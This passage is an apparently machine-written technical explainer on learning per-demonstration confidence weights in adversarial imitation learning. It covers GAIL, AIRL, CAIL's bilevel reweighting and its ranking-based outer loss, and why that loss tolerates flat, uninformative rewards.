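# Bilevel learning of demonstration confidence in adversarial imitation

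## Learning from demonstrations of unequal quality

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of someone else's attempts. Each recording, or demonstration, lists the states the demonstrator passed through (for a robot, joint angles and object positions) and the action taken in each. Engineers use this method when a numerical reward is hard to write down, or when a carelessly written one would produce unwanted behavior. Most imitation algorithms assume that an expert supplied every demonstration, which is rarely true of real collections. One remedy is to give each demonstration, or each state-action pair in it, a confidence weight that sets how much it counts in training, but these weights are hard to find.

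In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained a robot arm to pick up a bottle, avoid an obstacle and put the bottle down on a platform. They crafted 200 training trajectories by hand to mimic demonstrators of different skill. In the best ones, the arm takes the shortest path around the obstacle. In others, it makes a detour, which wastes energy but still delivers the bottle. Some trajectories never reach the platform, and in some the arm hits the obstacle. Sorting all 200 by hand would be slow, and discarding the bad ones would lose usable material, since a trajectory that ends in a collision may begin with a good grasp.

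### What a plain imitator learns from a mixture

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The usual measure of how well a trajectory went is its return, the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\eta = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

In the robot-arm task, the true reward is a small penalty at each step, which grows with the arm's speed and the bottle's distance from the target, plus a penalty of 2,000 for dropping the bottle or moving the obstacle. The experimenters use this reward to grade the finished policy, but the learner has no access to it.

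The simplest way to imitate is behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. Its known weakness is compounding error. A slightly wrong action puts the robot in a state that the demonstrations cover less well, which makes its next action worse, and the robot drifts further off. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that cloning therefore tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

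Compounding error is a separate problem from mixed quality, and curing it does not cure the other. To see why, it helps to describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

A policy's expected return is then $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in $\rho_\pi$. Suppose a share $\nu_i$ of the data comes from policy $\pi_i$, whose expected return is $\eta_i$. The data then have the occupancy measure $\sum_i \nu_i\rho_{\pi_i}$, which is also the occupancy measure of exactly one policy. By linearity, that policy's expected return is $\sum_i \nu_i\eta_i$, the average over the mixture. If half of the trajectories have a return of 100 and the other half have a return of 0, a perfect imitator has an expected return of 50. Collecting more demonstrations in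 the same proportions only brings the imitator closer to 50.

### Adversarial imitation: GAIL and AIRL

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), matches occupancy measures directly. It trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ is a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. The policy earns reward for pairs that the discriminator mistakes for demonstrated ones. Together they solve

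$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and $\lambda$ sets how much that randomness counts. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which changes nothing of substance.)

Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. The program first runs the current policy to collect fresh state-action pairs and takes a gradient step that makes the discriminator better at separating them from the demonstrations. It then takes a reinforcement learning step, which adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$. For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{demo}}/(p_{\text{demo}}+p_\pi)$, where $p_{\text{demo}}$ and $p_\pi$ are the normalized occupancy measures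 of the demonstrations and the policy. With that discriminator, and ignoring the entropy term, the policy minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ and is zero only when they are identical.

GAIL works well on clean data. In Ho and Ermon's tests on a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning never passed 60 percent of expert performance. Cloning did need fewer demonstrations on Reacher, a simple two-link arm. Wang, Du and Xu (2023) point out in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* that when the data mixes good and bad demonstrations, the discriminator gives both the same label, so a policy that resembles the bad ones also collects high reward.

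GAIL has a second limitation, and it matters a great deal for learning weights. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, the discriminator can do no better than guess and outputs 0.5 everywhere. Nothing in it then distinguishes a good state from a bad one, so it cannot serve as a reward function. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by fixing the discriminator's form. Their method, AIRL, belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward function from behavior. Its discriminator is

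$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a|s)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $f$ is a learned function. The current policy's own action probability goes straight into the formula. AIRL rewards the policy with $\log D - \log(1-D)$, and a line of algebra turns this into $f - \log\pi(a|s)$: the learned function plus a bonus for randomness. At the end of training $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but $f$ is not flat. It equals $\log\pi(a|s)$, and so still ranks actions.

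Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to any reward, for any function $\Phi$, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so optimal behavior alone is not enough to determine whether the reward includes such a "shaping" term. AIRL models the shaping separately by writing $f = g + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ estimates the reward and $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant when the environment is deterministic and both $g$ and the true reward depend only on the state. The reward computed from the discriminator is called the induced reward, and its sum along a trajectory is the induced return.

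The proof also assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. Given a mixture, AIRL finds a reward that makes the mixture look sensible. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they trained AIRL on a simulated four-legged robot without any optimal demonstrations. The return rose early in training, then fell and settled at the average return of the demonstrations. That average is closer to an upper limit than to an expected result. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) ran GAIL on eight Atari games, and it beat the average demonstration on only one, even though they had given it copies of the best demonstrator to learn from.

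### Two earlier uses of quality information

To beat the average demonstration, an imitator needs outside information about which demonstrations are better. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) used confidence scores. A score is the probability that a given state-action pair came from the optimal policy, and only some of the pairs need one. Their first method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to predict scores for the remaining pairs and then runs GAIL with every pair weighted by its score. Errors in the first stage carry over into the second, so they also built IC-GAIL, which skips the classifier. It mixes the policy's own data with the non-optimal part of the demonstrations and trains the policy until the mixture matches the whole demonstration set, which requires the policy to behave optimally. Both methods need an annotator to give individual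 state-action pairs calibrated scores between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues argue that this takes less skill than performing the task, as a basketball fan can judge a play without being able to make it. Their experiments did not test that argument, because a classifier trained on the demonstration data, rather than a person, scored 20 percent of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues doubt that people would agree on the scores, because a cautious annotator and an optimistic one may rate the same demonstration quite differently.

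T-REX, introduced by Brown and colleagues, requires less from the annotator, who only ranks the trajectories, either by comparing pairs or by rating each one on a scale. A neural network $\hat r(s)$ then learns a reward for each state such that better trajectories get higher totals. If $\hat R_i$ is the network's total for trajectory $i$, the model's probability that trajectory $j$ is better than $i$ is $\exp\hat R_j/(\exp\hat R_i+\exp\hat R_j)$, and training raises this probability for the pairs that the annotator ordered that way. To get more training data from a small ranking, T-REX uses thousands of short clips cut from the ranked trajectories and gives each clip the rank of its source. Ordinary reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ then produces the policy. Because the policy doesn't imitate the demonstrations, it can outperform the best one, and it did so on seven of the eight Atari games.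 Ranking is easier than scoring, but people still make mistakes. Brown and colleagues showed pairs of game videos to crowd workers, took six votes per pair and dropped the pairs that ended in a tie or in "Not Sure". The remaining labels agreed with the true order between 63 and 88 percent of the time, depending on the game.

The confidence methods use the whole demonstration set but need numerical confidence scores, which people may not be able to give reliably. T-REX needs only a ranking, but it learns its reward from the ranked trajectories alone, so if someone has ranked ten of 200 demonstrations, the other 190 have no effect on the reward.

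### Bilevel problems and learned example weights

A third option is to learn the weights from a small amount of trusted data. This is a bilevel problem, an optimization whose objective depends on the solution of another optimization.

Take two cheap thermometers that read 10 and 20 degrees in the same room. The inner problem is to estimate the temperature $\theta$ when the first reading has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$:

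$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta\; w(\theta-10)^2 + (1-w)(\theta-20)^2 = 20 - 10w.$$

A borrowed precision instrument shows 12 degrees. The outer problem is to choose the $w$ that minimizes $(\theta^*(w)-12)^2$, which gives $w = 0.8$. The outer objective depends on $w$ only through the inner solution $\theta^*(w)$. The weight is worth having because it remains useful after the precision instrument is returned.

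Here the inner problem can be solved with a formula. But when the inner problem is training a neural network, each candidate set of demonstration weights requires a full training run, so applying the method literally takes too much computation.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, met this problem in image classification, where training sets contain wrong labels and some classes are rare. Older weighting rules looked at each example's training loss, and they contradicted one another. For wrong labels the usual advice was to favor examples with low loss, since those are probably clean. For rare classes it was to favor high loss, since those are probably the neglected minority. A dataset with both defects satisfies neither rule, and Ren and colleagues concluded that a small, clean validation set is necessary to settle what "better" means.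 With $f_i$ as the loss on training example $i$ and $f^v_j$ as the loss on trusted example $j$, they wrote

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i f_i(\theta), \qquad w^* = \arg\min_{w\ge 0}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f^v_j(\theta^*(w)).$$

Ren and colleagues avoided the nested training runs by replacing the full inner solution with a single look-ahead step. At each iteration, the program takes one trial training step on a small batch and computes how each example's weight would affect the loss on the trusted set. An example gets weight only if its gradient points in the same direction as the trusted set's gradient. Training takes about three times as long as usual. They explain that a network trained only on the clean data would overfit badly because there is so little of it.

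Their weights are recomputed for every batch. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) kept the trusted set and the look-ahead step but learned a reusable rule for assigning weights. The rule is a small network with one hidden layer, trained using the trusted set, that takes an example's training loss as input and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. In their tests on unbalanced image collections, ten trusted images per class were enough to train it. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) places both papers in a common framework called "meta reweighting" and analyzes how the weights evolve during training.

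Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning (CAIL), the 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues, applies the same construction to imitation, though their paper cites a textbook on bilevel optimization and neither of the two reweighting papers. State-action pairs replace the training images, and each has its own confidence weight. The inner learner is AIRL, trained on the weighted demonstrations. A ranking set replaces the clean validation images. It consists of a few trajectories whose order by true return is known, and in the main experiments it held 5 percent of the demonstrations, or ten out of 200. An outer loss penalizes the learned reward for putting those trajectories in the wrong order, and CAIL adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, using a gradient taken through a trial training step. CAIL uses AIRL because the outer loss needs a reward to check and GAIL does not recover one, though Zhang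 and colleagues present the framework as open to any imitation algorithm with a compatible outer loss. The method takes from T-REX the use of rankings, which take little effort to annotate, and from 2IWIL the idea of reweighting every demonstration. Because the reward is learned from the whole weighted set, the few rankings only have to guide the weights.

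## Putting weights into an adversarial imitation learner

In the earlier half-and-half mixture of trajectories with returns of 100 and 0, counting each good trajectory twice and ignoring the bad ones raises the average return of the data from 50 to 100. CAIL's definition of ideal confidence extends this idea to single state-action pairs. Let $p_d(s,a)$ be the normalized occupancy measure of the demonstrations. A confidence weight $\beta(s,a)$ turns it into a new distribution,

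$$p_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \beta(s,a)\,p_d(s,a),$$

and Zhang and colleagues take this to be the distribution that some policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ produces. The ideal confidence $\beta^*$ is the weighting that gives $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the highest expected return. Because probabilities sum to 1, the weights must average 1 over the data.

Zhang and colleagues describe the confidence of a pair as its likelihood of appearing in a well-performing policy, but they define $\beta$ as the ratio of how often the better policy visits the pair to how often the demonstrators do. Unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. In 2IWIL, Wu and colleagues convert their probability scores into such ratios by dividing each score $r(s,a)$ by $\alpha$, the share of the data that comes from the optimal policy. In CAIL's two standard simulated tasks, 20 percent of the demonstrations come from the optimal policy, so a pair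 that only this policy visits would have a weight of 5.

### What reweighting can reach

Where $p_d$ is zero, $\beta p_d$ is also zero, so no weighting can add an action that nobody demonstrated. If every demonstrator passed the obstacle on the right, the weighted data contain no route on the left, even if that route is shorter. Weights can, however, combine parts of different demonstrations into a policy that is better than any of them. Suppose a task has two moves, and each earns 1 if done well and 0 if done badly. Demonstrator A makes a good first move and a bad second one, and B does the reverse, so both have a return of 1. If both first moves lead to the same middle state, a weight of 2 on the good moves and 0 on the bad ones describes a policy with a return of 2.

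Now suppose that the good first move leads to state X and the bad one to state Y. A then makes the bad second move in X, and B makes the good second move in Y. The same weights now describe an agent that always makes the move leading to X but ends up in Y, which no policy can do.

A distribution $d$ belongs to a real policy only if the visits to each state add up:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s|s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

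Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $T(s|s',a')$ is the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$. Methods that reweight recorded data for reinforcement learning, such as *COptiDICE* (2022), impose this "Bellman flow" condition explicitly. If the weights satisfy it, the corresponding policy takes each action in a state with probability proportional to $\beta p_d$. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this formula for finite problems.

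CAIL's definition omits the condition. The weights in 2IWIL satisfy it when the scores are correct, because $r\,p_d/\alpha$ is then the optimal policy's distribution. Weights that an optimizer adjusts freely may not satisfy it.

### The weighted losses

In CAIL, the weights enter AIRL through the discriminator, which minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p_d}\big[\beta(s,a)\log D(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big].$$

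A demonstrated pair with a weight of 3 counts as much as three identical pairs with a weight of 1. The second term, which covers the policy's own behavior, has no weights.

The policy then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a) - \log(1 - D(s,a))\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues print the same expression but call it a loss that the policy minimizes, which appears to be a sign error. Their discriminator loss raises $D$ on demonstrated pairs, so a policy that minimized the expression would learn to produce pairs that look least like the demonstrations, the opposite of the aim they describe. In AIRL as Fu and colleagues define it, the policy maximizes this expression. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since CAIL's trained policies complete their tasks, but anyone who copies the formula into code will train the policy in the wrong direction. Fu and colleagues make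 a similar slip in their background section, where they swap the two terms in the reward of an earlier trajectory-level method.

The weights do not appear in $J$ and affect the policy only through the discriminator, so a change in $\beta$ has no effect on behavior until the discriminator has trained with the new value.

### A weight is an added reward

To find the best discriminator for fixed weights and a fixed policy, consider one state-action pair. Its contribution to the loss is

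$$-\beta p_d \log D - p_\pi \log(1-D),$$

where $p_\pi$ is the policy's normalized occupancy measure. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $\beta p_d/D = p_\pi/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^* = \frac{\beta p_d}{\beta p_d + p_\pi}, \qquad \log D^* - \log(1-D^*) = \log\beta + \log\frac{p_d}{p_\pi}.$$

With all weights equal to 1, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the demonstrators visit a state-action pair to how often the policy does. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) use this result to explain AIRL in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. A confidence weight $\beta$ adds $\log\beta$ to that reward.

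These additions accumulate along a trajectory. If every pair in a 50-step trajectory has a weight of 2, the undiscounted induced return rises by $50 \times 0.693 = 34.7$. Trajectories in Reacher, one of CAIL's test tasks, have this length. In CAIL's robot-arm task, a trajectory can last 2,000 steps, so the same doubling could add 1,386. Halving the weights subtracts as much as doubling adds. The optimizer can therefore move a ranked trajectory up or down the order directly by changing its weights, and it could memorize the ranking this way.

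Averaged over the policy's behavior, the reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\beta] - \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_d) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, \beta p_d).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The left side describes a learner that receives $\log\beta$ as a reward and is penalized for deviating from the demonstrations. The right side describes the same learner as matching the reweighted data. The two descriptions are equivalent when the weights average 1.

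The left side also shows that weights describing no real policy can fail to improve the learner without making training crash. Suppose the two-move task in which the first moves lead to different states has weights of 1.9 and 0.1 instead of 2 and 0. Every demonstrated route then contains one pair with a high weight and one with a low weight, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\beta]$ is the same for all of them (ignoring discounting). Only the penalty distinguishes one policy from another, and it is smallest for the original half-and-half mixture. The learner therefore ends up with a return of 1, the same as it would without weights.

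This "reverse" divergence, with the policy's distribution first, penalizes a policy heavily for going where the target data are sparse and only lightly for skipping part of the target. An imitator with limited flexibility therefore tends to settle on one style of behavior in a mixture. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, point out that without further information this style is arbitrary and depends on the initialization. Adding $\log\beta$ shifts the choice toward the demonstrators with higher weights.

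### How AIRL's structured discriminator changes this

The calculation so far lets $D$ take any value at each pair. If AIRL's form, $D = \exp f/(\exp f + \pi(a|s))$, can still reach the best discriminator, solving for $f$ gives

$$f^* = \log\beta(s,a) + \log p_d(s,a) - \log p_\pi(s),$$

where $p_\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits the state. The weight again appears as an added $\log\beta$. The policy's reward is $f - \log\pi(a|s)$, which restores the full ratio from the previous section.

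*f-IRL* (2020) argues that AIRL's $f^*$ is not a fixed reward function because it depends on the current policy. It also concludes that AIRL does not minimize the reverse divergence, contrary to Ghasemipour and colleagues. The first point is sound, but it does not change the reward the policy receives at a given step, because subtracting $\log\pi$ from $f$ yields the log ratio whichever form the discriminator has. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also derives AIRL's reward as that log ratio.

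In practice, the dependence on the policy matters most late in training. If the policy matches the reweighted data exactly, so that $p_\pi = \beta p_d$, the weights cancel out of the log ratio $\log\beta + \log(p_d/p_\pi)$, which is then zero everywhere. The structured $f^*$ becomes $\log\pi(a|s)$, which retains only the relative weights of different actions in the same state. The 34.7 figure therefore holds for a policy that has not yet adapted to the new weights. This is the relevant case for an update that looks one discriminator step ahead, but the figure is not a prediction of the induced return after full training.

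AIRL's further split of $f$ into a reward part $g$ and a shaping part, $f = g + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, raises the question of which function to add up when computing the induced return. Along a trajectory of $T$ steps the shaping terms cancel in pairs, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t f_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t g_t + \gamma^T h(s_T) - h(s_0).$$

Ranking by $f$ and ranking by $g$ therefore give the same order for two trajectories with the same length, start and end, but may give different orders for a successful trajectory and one that ends in a collision. If $g$ depends only on the state, as Fu and colleagues recommend for recovering a transferable reward, it cannot represent different weights for two actions in the same state. Any such difference can only come from the value of $h$ at the next state.

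Zhang and colleagues write CAIL's induced reward only as a function of the discriminator's parameters and don't specify which of these versions they use. They describe the discriminator as one network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which fits an unstructured classifier better than a separate $g$ and $h$. The choice matters when reimplementing the method, because an unstructured discriminator, like GAIL's, can no longer rank anything once imitation succeeds.

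### One weight per trajectory or per pair

CAIL gives each state-action pair its own weight, which helps when a trajectory has a good grasp but ends in a collision. A single weight for the whole trajectory must either keep the collision or discard the grasp. The two-move task shows that, in principle, weights on pairs can sometimes beat the best demonstration. Weights on whole trajectories can at most match it, because they only average the returns already in the data.

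Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, also argue that one score for a trajectory, or even for a segment, is too coarse, and that scoring every step by hand is impractical. They score each step geometrically, by checking whether the robot is moving roughly straight toward its target. They report that this raised the success rate of their baseline by an average of 40.3 percent. The rule suits only tasks, or stages of tasks, where a straight path is right, but it shows that step-level scores can be useful when they come from a reliable source.

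CAIL has much less information from which to learn its weights. In Reacher, it learns 10,000 weights, one for each state-action pair in 200 trajectories of 50 steps. Ten ranked trajectories provide only 45 pairwise comparisons, and each compares trajectory totals, so it does not identify which step made the difference. The discriminator has to make up for the missing information by treating similar state-action pairs alike. Zhang and colleagues report that, across five demonstrators, those with higher returns had higher average learned weights. This supports the weights as a measure of a demonstrator's overall quality, but these averages cannot show whether the weights separate good steps from bad ones within a trajectory, which is the reason for weighting each pair separately.

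Weighting whole trajectories takes only 200 weights in the same task. It also keeps the weighted data closer to something a policy can do, since each trajectory happened. But if starting positions are random, high weights may favor trajectories that began in an easy position, and the policy cannot choose where it starts. With a ranking set as small as CAIL's, it is sensible to start with trajectory weights and then test whether pair weights improve the true return.

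### Free parameters or a network

CAIL stores each weight as a separate number and adjusts it directly. This is simple and allows any pattern of weights, but a weight changes only when its pair is in the current training batch, and new demonstrations have no learned weights. A network that takes $(s,a)$ as input and outputs $\beta$ shares information between similar pairs and can weight new data immediately. It is also less able to fit the ranking by giving arbitrary values to isolated pairs, although a large enough network can still do so.

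The classifier in 2IWIL is a network of this kind. Wu and colleagues needed to train it with a loss that yields calibrated probabilities, which the logistic loss does and the hinge loss doesn't. Their estimate of the training error sometimes became negative, which led to overfitting, so they had to add a correction. CAIL has no scores to train a classifier on, so a weight network would have to learn through the outer loss.

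Wang, Xu and colleagues avoid both options by calculating the weights from the discriminator and the policy. They derive an ideal weight equal to the exponential of a scaled advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the demonstrators' average behavior in that state. The logarithm of the weight is therefore the scaled advantage, which is consistent with its role here as an added reward. Their method needs no rankings, but it replaces the unknown advantage with the log probability of the demonstrators' actions, which makes common actions more common and rare ones rarer. This helps when most demonstrations are good and the mistakes differ from one another, but it doesn't protect against a bad habit that most demonstrators share.

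Whichever option a builder chooses, the weights must stay positive or zero. If a weight is negative, the term $-\beta p_d\log D$ falls without limit as $D$ approaches zero, so the discriminator can keep reducing its loss by rejecting that pair. CAIL's update, as written, is an ordinary gradient step that doesn't prevent negative weights. Writing $\beta = e^b$ and learning $b$ keeps the weights positive, and $b$ is then the term added to the reward.

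A weight of zero removes a pair from the demonstrations but doesn't mark it as a mistake. Bu and colleagues compare this kind of filtering with an objective that gives bad pairs a negative reward, and they find that the penalty matches human intent better. CAIL's weighted loss filters. A demonstrated collision with a weight of zero adds nothing to the discriminator's training, so the policy learns to avoid it only if it produces similar pairs itself and the discriminator rejects them.

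### Normalizing the weights

Zhang and colleagues divide the weights by their mean, so that pair $i$ out of $n$ enters the discriminator loss with

$$\tilde\beta_i = \frac{n\,\beta_i}{\sum_{j=1}^n \beta_j}.$$

This makes $\tilde\beta p_d$ a probability distribution. Wu and colleagues do the same when they estimate $\alpha$ as the average confidence score and divide by it.

Without this step, multiplying every weight by a constant $c$ would add $\log c$ to the reward at each step. This would not change the ranking of trajectories of equal length. In CAIL's four-legged robot task, however, a fall ends the trajectory early, so the optimizer could rank all the long trajectories higher just by increasing $c$. The added constant would also affect the policy, rewarding it for prolonging an episode if positive and for ending it if negative.

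The formula in CAIL's appendix sums over the pairs. If the policy's term is an average, the implementation should divide that sum by $n$. Otherwise the size of the dataset acts as a very large weight on the demonstrations. The mean in the denominator should cover the whole dataset, as it does in CAIL's formula. With a per-batch mean, a batch containing only bad pairs would have its weights scaled back up to an average of 1.

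Even after normalization, one pair out of 10,000 could in principle have a weight of 10,000 while the others have 0. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i\beta_i)^2/\sum_i\beta_i^2$, is a useful check for this. If a fifth of the pairs have a weight of 5 and the rest have 0, it equals 2,000, the number of pairs with nonzero weight. If it falls to a few dozen, the discriminator is learning from almost no data, regardless of the outer loss.

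## Turning a few rankings into the outer loss

CAIL's outer loss measures how much the learned reward disagrees with the ranking set. Because of the loss's exact shape, a reward that gives every trajectory the same return gets a nearly perfect score.

### From an order to a number

The program first computes the induced return of each ranked trajectory by adding up the discriminator's reward $R'$ along it:

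$$\eta'_i = \sum_t \gamma^t R'(s_t,a_t).$$

It then goes through every pair of trajectories. The label $y$ is 1 if trajectory $i$ has a higher true return than trajectory $j$, and −1 otherwise. The signed gap $z = y(\eta'_i - \eta'_j)$ is positive when the learned reward puts the pair in the right order. Zhang and colleagues define the loss for one pair as

$$\mathrm{RK}(z) = \begin{cases} \max(0, -z) & \text{if } |z| > \epsilon,\\[4pt] \dfrac{(z-\epsilon)^2}{4\epsilon} & \text{if } |z| \le \epsilon, \end{cases}$$

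with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, and the outer loss is the sum over all pairs.

Outside the narrow band around zero, a correctly ordered pair adds nothing to the loss, and an incorrectly ordered pair adds the size of its gap. Inside the band, a piece of a parabola joins the two straight lines. This replaces the kink at zero with a very sharp but smooth bend, since a kink would violate the assumptions of the convergence proof.

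Suppose that in the robot-arm task, trajectory A follows the shortest path, B makes a detour, and C hits the obstacle. The true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C. Suppose their induced returns are 12, 14 and 5. A and C are in the right order with a gap of 7, so they add 0 to the outer loss, and so do B and C. A and B are in the wrong order by 2, so they add 2, and the total loss is 2.

### What the loss scores

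Zhang and colleagues describe the outer loss as an evaluation of the learned model. In the caption to their overview diagram, the updated model generates new trajectories, which the outer loss then evaluates. But they write the loss they implement as a function of the discriminator's parameters alone, and it uses only trajectories recorded before training began. Replacing the trained policy with one that leaves the robot arm motionless would therefore not change the outer loss until the discriminator trained again.

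The outer loss therefore scores a reward function on recorded trajectories and does not measure what the policy does. A low loss is evidence of a good policy only if the reward ranks the trajectories the policy can produce, including those unlike any demonstration, as well as it ranks the recorded ones. The policy must also maximize that reward.

The Atari experiments of Brown and colleagues show how weak this link can be. They compared the returns predicted by T-REX's learned reward with the true returns, on both the demonstrations and trajectories outside the training set. The two agreed poorly on Hero and Q\*bert. On Hero, the policy scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. But on Q\*bert the policy scored about 32,000, against a best demonstration of 800, because it had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge. To know how good the policy is, a builder has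 to run it and grade the results.

### A tie costs almost nothing

If two trajectories have equal induced returns, then $z = 0$ and the pair's loss is $\epsilon/4 = 2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. A reward that gives A, B and C the same return, and so ranks nothing, has a total loss of $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The reward in the example correctly put the collision last and made one mistake, but its loss is 2, more than 200,000 times as high.

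The same thing happens with CAIL's ten ranked trajectories. If all 45 pairs are tied, the loss is about 0.00011. A reward that orders 44 pairs correctly and gets the last one wrong by only 0.01 has a loss about 90 times as high.

The *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) gives the slope of the loss as −1/2 at a tie, −1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 once a correct gap exceeds $\epsilon$. At an exact tie, the gradient therefore still moves the returns toward the correct order, but it disappears when the gap reaches $\epsilon$, which is 0.00001. For induced returns in the tens, that gap is close to rounding error. Zhang and colleagues wrote CAIL in PyTorch, a software library that stores numbers in single precision by default. Above 128, neighboring single-precision numbers are more than 0.00001 apart, so the smoothed part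 of the loss applies only to exact ties for returns of that size.

The margin $m$ is also zero by default in PyTorch's standard *MarginRankingLoss*, which computes $\max(0, m - z)$, so a tie gives zero loss. The function averages the loss over pairs by default, whereas CAIL's formula sums it. With 45 pairs, switching between the two changes the effective learning rate of the weights by a factor of 45.

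Uninformative rewards are also a problem for other methods that learn rewards from imperfect demonstrations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) look for all rewards under which each demonstrator is within a stated amount of optimal. A constant reward always qualifies, since every policy is optimal under it. They suggest requiring a minimum performance gap between better and worse demonstrators, or choosing the reward that most favors the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy. A positive margin in a ranking loss serves the same purpose as the minimum gap.

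### Losses that penalize a tie

T-REX takes its probability that one trajectory is better than another from the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the ranked order:

$$\mathrm{BT}(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z}).$$

A tie gives a probability of one half and a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. A hinge loss with a positive margin, $\max(0, m - z)$, equals $m$ at a tie and reaches zero only when $z$, the gap in the correct direction, is at least $m$.

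The three losses also differ in how they affect the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged, but it changes all three losses. For the example with induced returns of 12, 14 and 5, the totals are:

| Loss | As given | All three equal | Best scaling factor | Total at that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | 2 | 0.0000075 | about 0.000001 | 0.0000038 |
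| Bradley-Terry | 2.13 | 2.08 | about 0.3 | 1.22 |
| Hinge, $m = 1$ | 3 | 3 | about 0.14 | 1.29 |

As long as one pair is in the wrong order, shrinking the reward reduces CAIL's loss almost to zero. The hinge and Bradley-Terry losses also fall when the reward shrinks, because one of the three pairs is wrong, but they rise again if it shrinks too far. When every pair is in the right order, CAIL's loss does not push the scale up or down. The hinge loss widens the gaps until they all reach $m$. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so it pushes the scale up without limit unless something restrains it. Brown and colleagues rescale the reward after fitting it, either by dividing it by its standard deviation or by passing it through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1.

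CAIL's optimizer cannot rescale the reward at will, because it controls only the weights and the discriminator still has to fit the weighted data. It might still be able to game the outer loss by choosing weights that flatten the induced returns, and the loss would not penalize this.

Replacing CAIL's loss with Bradley-Terry is a one-line change, but the induced returns need rescaling first. When gaps are large, $\log(1+e^{-z})$ is almost identical to $\max(0,-z)$, and doubling the weights along a Reacher trajectory can shift its undiscounted induced return by 34.7, which is large enough for this to happen. Dividing the induced returns by a constant, chosen so that typical gaps are around 1, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss in the range where it rewards clearer separation. The constant should stay fixed during training, because dividing by the current spread of the returns would make a nearly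 flat reward look well separated.

A further option fixes the scale directly. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, train the reward $R$ toward 0 on the worse behavior in each pair and toward a chosen value $k$ on the better one:

$$L_k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{worse}}\big[R(s,a)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{better}}\big[(R(s,a)-k)^2\big].$$

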